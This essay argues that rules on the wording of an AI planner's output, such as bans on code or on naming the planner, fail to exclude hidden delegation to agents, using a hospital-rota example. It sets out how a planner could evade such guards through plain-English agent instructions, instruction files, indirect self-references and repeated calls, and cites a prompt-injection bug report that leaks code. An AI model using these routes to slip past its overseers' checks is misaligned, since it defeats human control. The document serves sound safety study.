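# Why rules about the wording of AI plans do not keep out hidden delegation to agents

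## What rules on a planner's output are meant to keep out

A *planner* is an AI system whose only output is a plan that others carry out. A *plan* is a text of instructions selected because the planner predicts that carrying it out will bring about a stated result. That reason for selection separates a plan from a forecast or a story. The *executor* of a step is whoever or whatever carries it out, such as a nurse, a software firm, a machine or another AI system. Planners appeal to people who worry about powerful AI because a planner changes nothing unless someone reads its plan and acts on it.

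Designers might also restrict the text itself. They could forbid computer code, any mention of the planner, or every word outside an approved list. These rules are meant to keep out plans that set an *agent* to work. An agent (or *optimizer*) is a system that chooses its actions for their effect on a goal and would choose differently if those effects were different. A ward manager who drops a new shift pattern because it has made the queues longer is an agent. A thermostat is not, because it would keep chilling a cold room if someone wired it to a cooling unit by mistake.

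### The hospital plan

Suppose that a hospital group asks a planner how to cut the average wait in its emergency departments from 240 to 120 minutes within a year. The planner returns five steps:

1. Count last year's arrivals at each department by hour and by weekday.
2. Where arrivals peak before noon, start the second doctors' shift at 11:00 instead of 14:00.
3. Open a desk for minor injuries, with two nurses, from 10:00 to 22:00.
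4. Have the wards discharge patients before noon, so that emergency admissions find a free bed.
5. Build a system that keeps adjusting the rota until waits reach 120 minutes.

Steps 1 to 4 name actions. For example, the two nurses open their desk at ten whether or not the queue gets shorter. Step 5 names a result, and somebody or something else has to work out how to reach it. A step like this, which gives an executor a goal and lets it choose the means, is called *delegation*.

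The finished system might move a few shifts by an hour. It might also cancel leave, strip the wards of nurses at night, or put so few clerks on the registration desk that patients queue before their recorded waiting time begins. The sentence rules out none of these actions and gives nobody the power to switch the system off. Still, step 5 delegates openly, and an attentive board member would ask about it. The harder case is *hidden delegation*, which a reader or filter of the plan's text does not recognise as delegation.

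### The tool AI debate

The best-known case for a machine that only advises is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His model for such a machine was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

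Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that score well. He observed that programmers can separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, so they can leave execution out. He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user, since neither step of its program is an instruction to maximize anything. He answered the objection that a planner must go out and gather data by saying that it can recommend doing so and explain why.

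His alternative was an agent whose makers believed they had proved its goals to be harmless. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such an agent at more than 90 per cent, because nobody could have tested the proof against the world first. A written plan at least lets people pause before acting on it. In the hospital case, the board reads step 5, asks what this system would be allowed to do, and strikes the step out.

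In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute granted that a "planning Oracle" might turn out to be the best design, but disputed that it is a simple one. Holden Karnofsky had sketched a program that runs through all possible actions and reports the best. No program can do that for a large problem, so the plan it produces depends on the shortcuts in its search as well as on its goal. Reporting is no easier, because the full explanation of a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of positions.

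Designers could require plans that people understand, but then they must also score the explanations. If the score depends on how good the outcome is, a false explanation that leads the user to the good outcome scores as well as a true one. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a human gains by approving a machine's suggestion, so Karnofsky's pause has some value, but that value is unmeasured.

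*Tools versus agents* (Stuart Armstrong, 2012) raises the objection that bears most directly on delegation. Armstrong assumed a superintelligent tool with no objectives beyond the question put to it. The plans it ranks use every resource its users have, including the tool itself. A plan in which a very capable AI keeps working on the problem will usually rank above a plan without one, so the top of the list fills up with entries such as "create an AI with these motivations", ways of freeing the tool from its restrictions, and plans that bring the users back for more advice at every turn. In one of his examples, the tool scores its summaries by whether people in the future would agree with them, and a top-ranked plan is to make the tool into an agent that rewires human minds until people agree.

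The ranking alone is enough to produce all of this, even if the machine wants nothing. Armstrong concluded that a tool is only slightly safer than a free agent. One reader objected that he had assumed long chains of inference that no operator could inspect, and that objection is reasonable for a modest planner. But step 5 of the hospital plan needs only ordinary scheduling software, not superintelligence.

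### Why a search for plans that work favours delegation

During a year, a hospital may face early influenza, a broken scanner, a nurses' strike or the closure of a neighbouring hospital. Suppose ten such disruptions are possible, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of happening, and any one of them would keep waits above 120 minutes. A fixed list of steps then succeeds only if none of them happens, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If an agent on site can repair nine disruptions in ten, each does lasting harm with probability 0.02, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent.

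The figures are invented, but the gap is typical of long tasks in unpredictable environments. It would be hard for the planner to write every repair into the plan in advance, because disruptions can combine. Influenza during a strike needs a different response from the two separate remedies, and ten possible disruptions give 1,024 combinations. "Keep adjusting until" covers them all in three words. Karnofsky, arguing a different point, wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". A planner that ranks plans by their chance of success will find the same pattern.

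*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue reconstructed from a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, generalises the argument. If we listed every plan that might cure cancer and ranked them by how likely they are to work, most of the workable ones would rely on agents that pursue goals and acquire resources. The difficulty comes from the plans themselves, regardless of who or what listed them.

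A commenter replied that the argument has the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without endangering anyone. Nobody in the discussion could say where between chess and founding a ten-trillion-dollar company the argument begins to hold. One participant proposed that danger grows with the task's difficulty and its entanglement with the outside world. Another pointed out that even in chess no list of moves is long enough to serve as a plan, and that a practical plan might read "open with the pawn, look at the board, then ask for another plan", which hands the rest of the game back to the planner.

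The pressure to delegate is therefore separate from the danger of delegating. Surprises create the pressure, and a hospital has many of them, but the amount of harm depends on what the resulting agent can do.

A more basic reply is that an advisory system need not choose its output for the effects that output will have. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader insisted that a tool only reports correctly which plans would lead to a high value of P, without trying to bring one about. Another reader thought the answer depended on how P is defined. If P takes account of how people will react to seeing the plan, the output's effects matter again. If P ignores those reactions, the incentive to mislead people disappears, but it becomes harder to specify what a good plan is.

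The defence works for the act of showing the plan but less well for the plan's content. Even an honest report of the plan most likely to reach 120 minutes describes a plan picked for its effects, and that plan may include step 5.

An oracle could avoid even that if its answers were chosen for truth or resemblance instead of their effects. When asked what the managers of a well-run hospital would write, it would include step 5 only if such managers write steps like it. The argument doesn't apply to such a text, which is not yet a plan by the definition at the start. But the advice may be no better than what good managers already know. And if the hospital generates a hundred of these texts and keeps the one with the lowest predicted wait, the hospital itself is then selecting for effects.

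### Why it matters that created agents can be stopped

Step 5 might be harmless if staff could halt the rota system whenever it misbehaved. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made this a formal requirement in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and they study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. The agent must stop when someone presses the button, must not prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Their fourth requirement is that the agent should have an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Without this requirement, the button would stop the original agent but nothing that agent had started. Defining what counts as a subagent is a separate difficulty.

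The fourth requirement defeated the most promising design they examined. Let N be the agent's score for ordinary work and S its score for shutting down properly. The design makes the agent indifferent to the button by adding a correction f(a), which depends on the agent's earlier action a:

- if nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is N;
- if someone presses it, the utility is S + f(a), where f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a].

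The S terms cancel in the expected utility for the pressed case. Whether or not the button is pressed, the agent expects E[N | not pressed, a], so it gains nothing by protecting the button or by pushing it. But S no longer affects any earlier choice either. Soares and his co-authors imagine the agent writing control software for heavy building machinery. Making the machines respond to a stop command takes a little effort, which lowers N slightly. The agent will not make that effort, however small the loss in N and however large the penalty S assigns to machines that keep running.

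A planner that ranks hospital plans by predicted waits reaches the same result more directly. A stop switch takes time to build, and tired staff might use it, so the version of step 5 without one scores higher.

Soares and colleagues left the problem open. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to solve it with five separate utilities, weighted so that deference to humans and access to the switch come before the task. Nayebi also claims a bound on the probability of violations that extends to agents that create other agents, and proves that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. The guarantee, if it holds, depends on what the agent values, so it doesn't help someone who has only the text of a plan and a list of forbidden words.

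### Rules about text, and what a search does to them

A *syntactic restriction* is a rule that someone can check from the text alone, such as a list of banned or approved words. A *semantic property* is a property of what happens when executors carry out the plan, however it is worded. A ban on the word *system* is a syntactic restriction, but the hospital cares about a semantic property, namely whether the plan puts a program that nobody can stop in charge of the rota.

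A text's effects depend on its *interpreter*, meaning anything that turns the text into actions by following it, such as a computer, a language model or a clerk. A clerk who is given the line "revise the rota as needed" may change two shifts and stop, while a software contractor may read the same line as an order to build a program that keeps optimizing the rota indefinitely.

A *guard* is a program that passes or blocks a plan before anyone carries it out. It is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden plan, even if it also blocks permitted ones, so a sound guard can be useless if it blocks everything. A *monitor* watches actions during execution and can stop them. A *plan audit* examines what each step would set in motion, who would decide what, and within which limits. Restrictions on wording are attractive because a guard can enforce them easily, and they would be enough if a plan's wording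 reliably indicated its effects.

A planner that searches for the best option tends to find plans that a rule allows but was meant to exclude. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why. When a search settles on X, the designers add a rule that excludes X. Whatever made X score well has not changed, so the next choice is likely to be a similar option that the rule does not cover. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts to research an unlisted one. Later it proposes to delegate the task, first by building a separate machine to administer the heroin and then by paying humans to do it.

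Arbital attaches three conditions: the system is searching for whatever serves its criterion, the field is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X, and the designers lack an exact description of what they value. In noughts and crosses, one can ban the centre square and be certain that no other square serves the same purpose, but English instructions to a hospital offer no such certainty. The article therefore favours having an AI choose among approved strategies, which are different from approved words, instead of among everything that nobody has yet banned.

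A commenter on the article doubted that reasonable people would ever build a maximizer and patch it with ad hoc penalties, since the approach looks doomed. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores whether learning could solve the problem. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase and receives the rule "don't break any white vases". It then breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours, where a sensible pupil would have inferred a rule about all vases. These are good reasons not to expect the crudest failures from a well-designed planner. However, a fixed list of banned words has the same flaw as the white-vase rule, because it covers only the words on it.

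The usual historical illustration is Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat that looked for new rules of thumb and used them. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) lists naval fleet design among the program's eight fields. The fleets were made up of spaceships in Traveller, a wargame in which players designed fleets under published rules. Games suited the program because it could run its own experiments only in fields that a computer can simulate (Lenat, 1983, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*).

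In 1981, a fleet designed with Lenat's program Eurisko won the tournament at the Origins games convention. Lenat brought many small, heavily armoured ships, while most rivals brought a few huge dreadnoughts. In a draft of rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, from a file dated February 1982, Housman (1982) remarked that the "Rocks" had won instead of the expected wedge-shaped star destroyers, and called for adjustments to the balance of play. Lenat and Eurisko won again in 1982. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites these events as a real case of a program repeatedly finding a nearby strategy after a patch.

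The record supports part of that. Hobby Pages (2025), a gaming blog whose writer could not find the 1982 fleet list, describes that fleet as almost the opposite of its predecessor, fast and unarmoured, though again numerous. It also reports that the permitted technology seems to have gone up a level each year, so the patch was not the only change, and that the organisers asked Lenat not to take part in 1983. Pete, a player who tried to reconstruct the tournaments 35 years later, found that accounts disagreed on whether special rules applied at all, and guessed that they "probably" did in 1982. He also credits the fleets to Lenat and the program together.

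So new rules, if they were in force, did not stop the same search from winning. But a spectator would not have recognised the winning design as the nearest one. This is worse for rules about wording than the textbook version, because a check for designs resembling last year's fleet would have let the new one through. Two plans are neighbours if they score well on the same goal, and they may look nothing alike.

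Both kinds of neighbour can occur in the hospital example. Suppose the guard blocks any plan containing the words "build a system". The planner still ranks plans by predicted waits, so it might now propose "commission software that revises the shifts every week until waits reach 120 minutes", which a second rule would catch. Or it might propose "install the supplier's current rota package with its default settings", which mentions no target or adjustment. If the supplier's default is an optimizer that aims for the shortest possible queue, this plan delegates just as much as step 5 did.

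## Banning code

The simplest rule on a planner's text forbids code, including source code, scripts, spreadsheet formulas and executable files. Suppose the planner had attached a 300-line program to step 5 of the hospital plan and asked the IT department to install it. The program would read the waiting times every night and rewrite the rota before morning. Few board members could tell from the code what it would do during a strike. The rule keeps the attachment from reaching them. The planner has to put everything into sentences, which somebody has to read and act on.

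A guard can enforce a rule like this very well. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint on filters for language model output, proves that a program can block every text containing a phrase from a fixed list and pass every other text. The check takes no more steps than the text has characters. The same holds for many patterns of phrases, and an algorithm can also check nested brackets, which most programming languages use. So if the rule fails, poor enforcement is not necessarily the reason.

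A ban on code fails on the original plan. "Build a system that keeps adjusting the rota until waits reach 120 minutes" contains no code, so the guard passes it and the IT department writes the program. A stricter reader might catch that sentence because it openly orders software. But the planner doesn't need anyone to write software, because of what makes a text count as code.

### What makes a text code

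The effect of the same 300 lines of code depends on what reads them. If they are printed and left in a drawer, no shifts change. If they are loaded onto a computer without an interpreter for their language, an error message appears. If the computer has an interpreter, the rota changes.

Conversely, text that nobody would call code can work as code. Suppose the planner adds a table of the number of doctors needed in each hour of the week. A ward clerk would take the table as advice, but rota software that imports such tables would treat every row as an order and assign the shifts. A guard that looks for code would let the table through, and blocking all tables would also remove the count of arrivals in step 1.

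Amer and his co-authors define this relation exactly. They describe a *recipient* as a function that maps each message to the sequence of actions the recipient performs on receiving it. A recipient is *instructable* if some mechanical translation turns every computer program into a message that makes the recipient perform exactly that program's actions. The definition allows the message to take any form, including a table, a poem or a polite letter, and whether it works as a program depends on the recipient.

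*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) divides any general-purpose computing system into a directive, a processor and a memory. The processor can be a person, who follows a book and works on paper, or a computer, which follows a program and works in its memory chips. It can also be a language model, which follows a *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its input, and works on the text it keeps extending. All three directives are texts, but people normally call only the computer's directive "code".

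Whether text in a plan counts as code depends on the interpreters available where people carry out the plan. If every conceivable interpreter counted, the word "code" would mean nothing, because some contrived machine could run any text, even a shopping list. A hospital could list its interpreters as its staff, its rota software, and any AI agents it pays for, but this list changes. When the hospital connects an agent to its rota, a sentence that only staff could act on last year becomes executable with no change to its wording. A rule about the text alone therefore depends on an assumed list of interpreters, which for the usual ban on code is a list of ordinary computers.

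### Step 5 in plain English

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about language models, describes AI agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a small program that somebody has already installed, for example to fetch a report or to edit a table. Suppose the hospital has connected such an agent to its waiting-time report and its rota, to save the clerks some typing. The planner can then replace its 300 lines with a paragraph:

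> Every Monday, look up last week's average wait. If it was above 120 minutes, work out which changes to the rota would bring it down, and enter them. Carry on until the average has stayed below 120 minutes for four weeks.

A clerk pastes the paragraph into the agent's task list. The agent's software sends it to the model with a description of the two tools. The model replies with a request for the report. The software fetches the report and adds the result, say 190 minutes, to the text. The model reads the longer text and requests a change to the Tuesday evening shift, which the software enters. A week later the software starts another round. The paragraph has a loop, a test, a stored value and a stopping condition, like a program, but no check for code flags it.

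Replacing the program with an instruction in English may also add delegation. The 300 lines might apply a fixed rule, such as adding a doctor wherever last week's queue passed forty patients, and a program like that is no more an agent than a thermostat is. The instruction "Work out which changes to the rota would bring it down" does delegate to an agent. So a planner that can't use its script and switches to the nearest plan that still works may delegate more than before. The ban also removes the formula for calculating the average wait, which delegates nothing.

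A ban on code in the plan does not keep code out of the hospital either. In June 2025 Willison asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to stop raw formatting marks from appearing in the previews of his web pages. He described the fault and the result he wanted mostly in English, and asked for tests. Codex took four minutes and twelve seconds to edit two templates and add a test, which passed. An agent with access to the rota and permission to run programs could likewise write the 300 lines itself from a plan that contains no code.

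### Any program as a prompt

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a prompt can in principle make one fixed model compute anything that a computer can compute. The property is called *Turing completeness*, after Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, which reads a sequence of symbols, or *tokens*, and produces the next one. The theorem states that there are a finite alphabet, a single transformer Γ of finite size and two translation routines such that, for every computable function φ, some prompt π satisfies

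readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x) for every input x on which φ is defined.

Here *tokenize* writes the input in the model's alphabet, *generate* runs Γ and appends each new token to the text until it stops, and *readout* extracts the answer from the result. Qiu and colleagues fix the transformer before anyone picks a function, so it cannot have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them. They fix the prompt before anyone picks an input, so it cannot be a list of answers, because the prompt is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs. *Tokenize* and *readout* run too briefly to do the computing themselves.

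Qiu and colleagues built the transformer for the proof by hand. They started from an imaginary machine with two endless tapes whose cells hold 0 or 1. The machine can only move one cell along a tape, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain value, or halt. Such machines can compute whatever a computer can. A prompt lists the instructions in an alphabet of 23 tokens, and a row of plus or minus signs gives the length of each jump.

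For example, the program "if the current cell of tape A holds 1, skip the next instruction; write 1 on tape A; halt" becomes a prompt consisting of the test, two plus signs and an end mark for the jump, then the write and the halt. If the cell holds 0, the transformer outputs a mark for a failed test, followed by the write and the halt. If the cell holds 1, it outputs a mark for a passed test, repeats the jump, and halts. The transformer has no tapes, so it records each step in its own output, called a *chain of thought*, and looks back over that record to recover the position on each tape and the contents of the cells. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t recorded steps.

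Unlike the paragraph about Mondays, these prompts are machine instructions in an odd notation, and a competent guard would probably block them as code. The theorem supports the narrower point that, once the interpreter is fixed, the text alone can determine whether a program adds two numbers or plays chess.

### How far the theorem is from a deployed model

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, an idealised attention mechanism that ignores everything except the best match, and room for a record of any length. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this describes a series of ever larger models, since longer computations need a longer input window and more precise numbers. A company deploys one model with one window size. In their analysis, what such a model can compute depends heavily on what the surrounding software does when the window fills up:

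- If the software replaces older text with summaries, the whole system has a constant amount of memory. It cannot even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical.
- If the software queues the text, feeds the model from the front and adds each new token at the back, the memory grows in proportion to the input.
- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing complete again.

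Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. But two such transformers in a loop, with a memory and a few simple tools, can carry out any computation.

Prompts also have limits. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts of manageable length cannot make one fixed transformer solve every possible task to a given standard. It also shows that finding the best prompt for a task is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in all cases. A planner might therefore fail to find a wording that makes a particular model perform a particular computation.

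These corrections to the headline claim are valid, but they do little to protect the hospital. The paragraph about Mondays requires one number, a comparison with 120 and a few edits to a table, at most 52 times a year. That is well within the limits of a deployed model, and commercial agents are already models running in a loop with a memory and tools.

Tests on real models support this. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a single system prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can imitate any computer. Lewandowski and his colleagues did the same with Meta's Llama 4 and a system of 1,857 rules. Both results require software that keeps feeding the model's output back to it beyond the normal context window.

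Lewandowski's group then got the same behaviour from networks with random weights, which had never seen a word of English, by training only a codebook to translate the symbols going in and out. Universality therefore seems to require little of a network, since a random one has it even though nobody could instruct that network with a sentence about shifts. In their account, training makes a model easier to program because ordinary language becomes a way of finding prompts that work. This ease of programming is what matters for a ban on code, and the Turing completeness of prompting is mostly beside the point.

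### Anthropic's research system

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a commercial product in which agents assign work to other agents by writing to them in prose. When a user asks a question, a lead agent analyses it and saves its plan to memory, because the software cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates *subagents*, each a separate model with its own tools and context window. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again and reports back. The lead agent reads the reports and decides whether to create more subagents. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

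The lead agent gives each subagent a written task description. According to Anthropic, a good description contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

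Anthropic reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test of research questions. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many. In its analysis of another test, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 per cent gain therefore reflects the use of more tokens at least as much as it reflects delegation. Still, anyone who selects plans by their results has a reason to prefer the plan with subagents.

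Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. The question contained no code and did not mention agents, so nobody could have predicted that number from it. Anthropic addressed the problem mainly by adding prose instructions to the prompts. These told the lead agent to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. The wording of the lead agent's instructions thus governed how many agents the system created, and small changes to it could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

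The loop, tools and memory in this system are ordinary software, so it does not prove that prose alone can create an agent. It does show that once an organisation has installed such software, the text that starts another agent can be a plain description of a task, which a ban on code would not cover. Willison found the same arrangement in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when he read the messages it exchanged with the model in June 2025. One of its tools launched a new agent from what the tool's description called "a highly detailed task description for the agent to perform autonomously". In that version the new agent could search and read files but could not change them, because of the tools Anthropic had given it. A rule about wording would not have imposed that limit.

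### Plain-text instruction files

Coding agents also take standing instructions from text files. Users write a note on how the agent should work and save it in the project's folder under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent reads it when it starts. The note can consist entirely of English sentences, and a guard that blocks executable files by type would let it through as a document. If a step in the hospital plan read "save the paragraph about Mondays as a note in the rota folder, under the usual name", an agent that later worked in that folder would read the paragraph as instructions, possibly long after the board had forgotten the plan.

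An agent may also act on text that nobody meant as an instruction to it. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, which Willison quoted when the company gave the agent internet access, warns of this with an invented bug report. The report contains a command that sends the project's latest changes to an outside website, along with a request to run it and provide the output. A human programmer might wonder why, but an agent that complies leaks the code. The command is a line of code, but it is harmless unless the reader follows the request, which is written in English.

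### What a code ban still achieves

Unlike English, code runs on a computer exactly as written, thousands of times a second, with nobody present. A ban on code takes that away and puts an interpreter between the plan and its effects. The interpreter may misread a step, ask what it means or refuse to carry it out. The board can also read the plan without hiring a programmer.

The loss of exactness is considerable. An interpreter that performs each step of a procedure correctly 99 times in 100 has a less than 1 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of completing 500 steps without a mistake. Qiao and colleagues tested models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. GLM-4.5-Air, the model whose errors they analysed, answered 73 per cent correctly in one attempt, and 83 per cent when it worked through the expressions one operation at a time, with a memory. Of the 216 remaining failures,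 66 came from wrong arithmetic, 60 from choosing the wrong operation, and 90 from answers cut short or in the wrong format. Stronger models exist, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026. But Anthropic also reports that its agents behave differently from run to run on identical prompts, and that one failed step can send an agent down an entirely different path. Amer and colleagues warn against treating an agent that reads documents as their ideal recipient, which follows every encoded program faithfully and never runs out of time or memory.

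Long procedures without feedback suffer most from the interpreter's errors. If a planner had to use English and a careless interpreter, it would have a hard time getting precise software, such as a scheduling algorithm in which every line has to be right, past the board. The paragraph about Mondays tolerates many more errors, because if the agent makes a bad change, the next report shows a longer wait and the agent tries something else. Feedback corrects many of the interpreter's mistakes, just as it corrects for the effects of influenza or a broken scanner. A code ban is therefore less effective against optimizers, which are what the hospital was worried about, than against fixed programs.

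A ban on code is worth having where the people or machines available to carry out a plan are slow, weak or likely to object. In 2012, when Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about machines that only advise, an English instruction to revise a rota every week needed a person to carry it out. The ban would have guaranteed a human reader at every step, though that reader might have obeyed without thinking. A hospital without AI agents still gets most of this benefit today.

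Each part of the benefit shrinks when agents are available. An agent works without anyone watching, and several agents working in parallel recover much of the lost speed. An agent that can write a program from the English description and run it also restores exactness. The hospital could keep more of the protection by barring AI agents from editing the rota, whatever a plan says. This rule restricts who may carry out a plan, and the hospital would enforce it through the rota software's access permissions, without a guard reading the plan.

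## Banning references to the planner

Another rule would forbid plans from naming the planner or telling anyone to consult it. Suppose the hospital plan ended with "every Monday, ask the planner for next week's rota". A guard with a list of the planner's names would block that line, leaving the hospital with a plan it could carry out alone.

The rule is meant to protect a design choice, the use of a short planning horizon. A planner's *horizon* is the stretch of future that counts towards the score of its plans. If the horizon is one week, nothing that happens after that week affects the score. Designers can keep the horizon short, for example by training on a supervisor's approval of single steps, as in *MONA* (2025). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning from human feedback, explains the appeal: a short-sighted agent has no incentive to accept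 a loss now for a gain later, so it does not carry out long-term plans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that such an agent is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

Repeated use could undo this. If each weekly plan leads to the next, the system may pursue one goal for a year even though each plan is short-sighted. The ban on references to the planner is meant to break the series.

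### Fifty-two one-week plans

Suppose the planner receives the current rota and last week's average wait, and returns the changes it predicts will bring next Sunday's figure closest to 120 minutes. In the first week it moves a doctor from the night shift to the late morning, and the wait falls from 240 to 237.5 minutes. The staff call it again on Monday with the new figures. If every call cuts the wait by 2.5 minutes, it reaches 120 minutes after 48 weeks. If influenza adds 15 minutes in February, the next call starts from the higher figure, and six more calls remove the extra 15 minutes.

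Each call to the planner covers the rota only through Sunday. But the hospital and the planner together keep adjusting the rota in response to its results, so the combination is an agent. This agent's goal lasts a year because the hospital keeps asking the planner the same question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one can view even a system that only answers questions as an agent that acts through its users' decisions.

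Engineers build such loops on purpose. In model predictive control, which is common in refineries and chemical plants, a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. AI agents run in a similar loop, which *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines as ending when the agent picks the action "halt". In the hospital, a clerk with a calendar runs the loop.

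Wiping the planner's memory between calls would not help much. A reader of *Tools versus agents* proposed a theorem-proving AI that resets after every problem, so that it cannot accumulate knowledge across runs. This is plausible for mathematics, where the problem contains almost nothing about the outside world. But a rota planner receives the rota and the waiting times with every call, which already show the effects of earlier calls.

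### How far ahead the series looks

A chain of one-week plans is less capable than a good one-year plan, and it can be worse for the hospital. Suppose that cancelling a week's leave cuts that week's wait by six minutes, but tired staff add one minute to the wait in each of the following ten weeks. A one-week planner recommends cancelling leave every week. From the eleventh week on, fatigue from the previous ten weeks adds ten minutes, so waits are four minutes longer than if nobody had ever cancelled leave. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a study of AI systems that change what their users want, describes the same pattern in recommender systems. A recommender that plans afresh at every step and counts only the immediate reward always chooses clickbait, although users lose trust in it. It would stop choosing clickbait if it planned over a longer horizon.

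A slightly longer horizon changes the series in another way. Suppose a pool of temporary doctors takes five minutes off the wait each week. Working them round the clock would take off 20 minutes for one week, after which they would all leave. A planner that makes a single four-week plan uses them normally for three weeks and exhausts them in the fourth, because it does not count the wait after that. But if the hospital calls the planner every Monday and carries out only the first week of each plan, it never carries out the fourth week, so the doctors stay.

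The series thus preserves a useful resource indefinitely, as a system with a long-term goal would. This is good when the resource is doctors, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that keeps lowering the wait, including the planner's own influence over the rota.

The horizon also depends on what the score measures. In 2016 YouTube recommended videos one at a time, but it scored each by the predicted viewing time for the whole session, including later videos. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results, and the predictions become accurate enough, the recommender's choices converge on those of a system that plans for the long run. The paper warns that accurate predictions are hard to obtain and that users change in the meantime.

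The hospital would be in this position if "progress towards 120 minutes" meant the predicted wait in December instead of next Sunday. In each call, the planner would then choose one week's changes based on their effects over the whole year, so it would not be short-sighted despite being described that way. Fifty-two rounds at one hospital are probably too few for convergence, but a supplier that retrains on data from hundreds of hospitals has far more to train on.

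### References that contain no name

Plans that bring the staff back for more advice tend to score well, whatever words they use. If the guard blocks the planner's name, the planner can use a description instead, such as "Before each change, take advice from whoever has best forecast waits at this hospital." In January the phrase may refer to an experienced bed manager. By June, after the planner has made twenty accurate forecasts, it refers to the planner. A guard that reads the plan in January can't detect this from the wording, because the phrase comes to refer to the planner only when the forecasting record changes.

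"The best available adviser" works in the same way, and so does a role such as "the author of the winter rota". If the guard banned every mention of advice, it would also block "ask the pharmacist to have discharge medicines ready by ten".

A plan can also send the staff to an equally capable substitute. The instruction "Have a commercial scheduling model review the rota each week" does not break the rule, because it refers to another company's product. An AI system still steers the hospital for a year, and the risk depends on what that system can do rather than on which system it is.

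Finally, a plan may make staff depend on the planner without referring to anyone. Suppose a manager has already scheduled a weekly call to the planner. A plan that lists shifts only up to Sunday doesn't need to tell the staff to come back, because on Monday they will have no rota and will call the planner again, as they did last week. If the planner's score depends on the waiting time in December, and it predicts that the staff will return, this plan may rank above a complete rota for the year, because each return allows a correction. A filter on wording cannot catch this, because no sentence in the plan creates the dependence.

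### Kleene's recursion theorem

The designers might go further and ban self-reference in general, with phrases such as "this plan" and "these instructions". But self-reference doesn't require any such phrase. Here is a short text on the pattern of an example in a set of lecture slides, UC Davis' *Programs that reference their own descriptions* (2013):

> Copy the next passage twice, putting quotation marks round the second copy: "Copy the next passage twice, putting quotation marks round the second copy:"

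The text consists of an instruction and a quotation of that instruction. A clerk who follows the instruction writes the quoted passage once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the entire text exactly.

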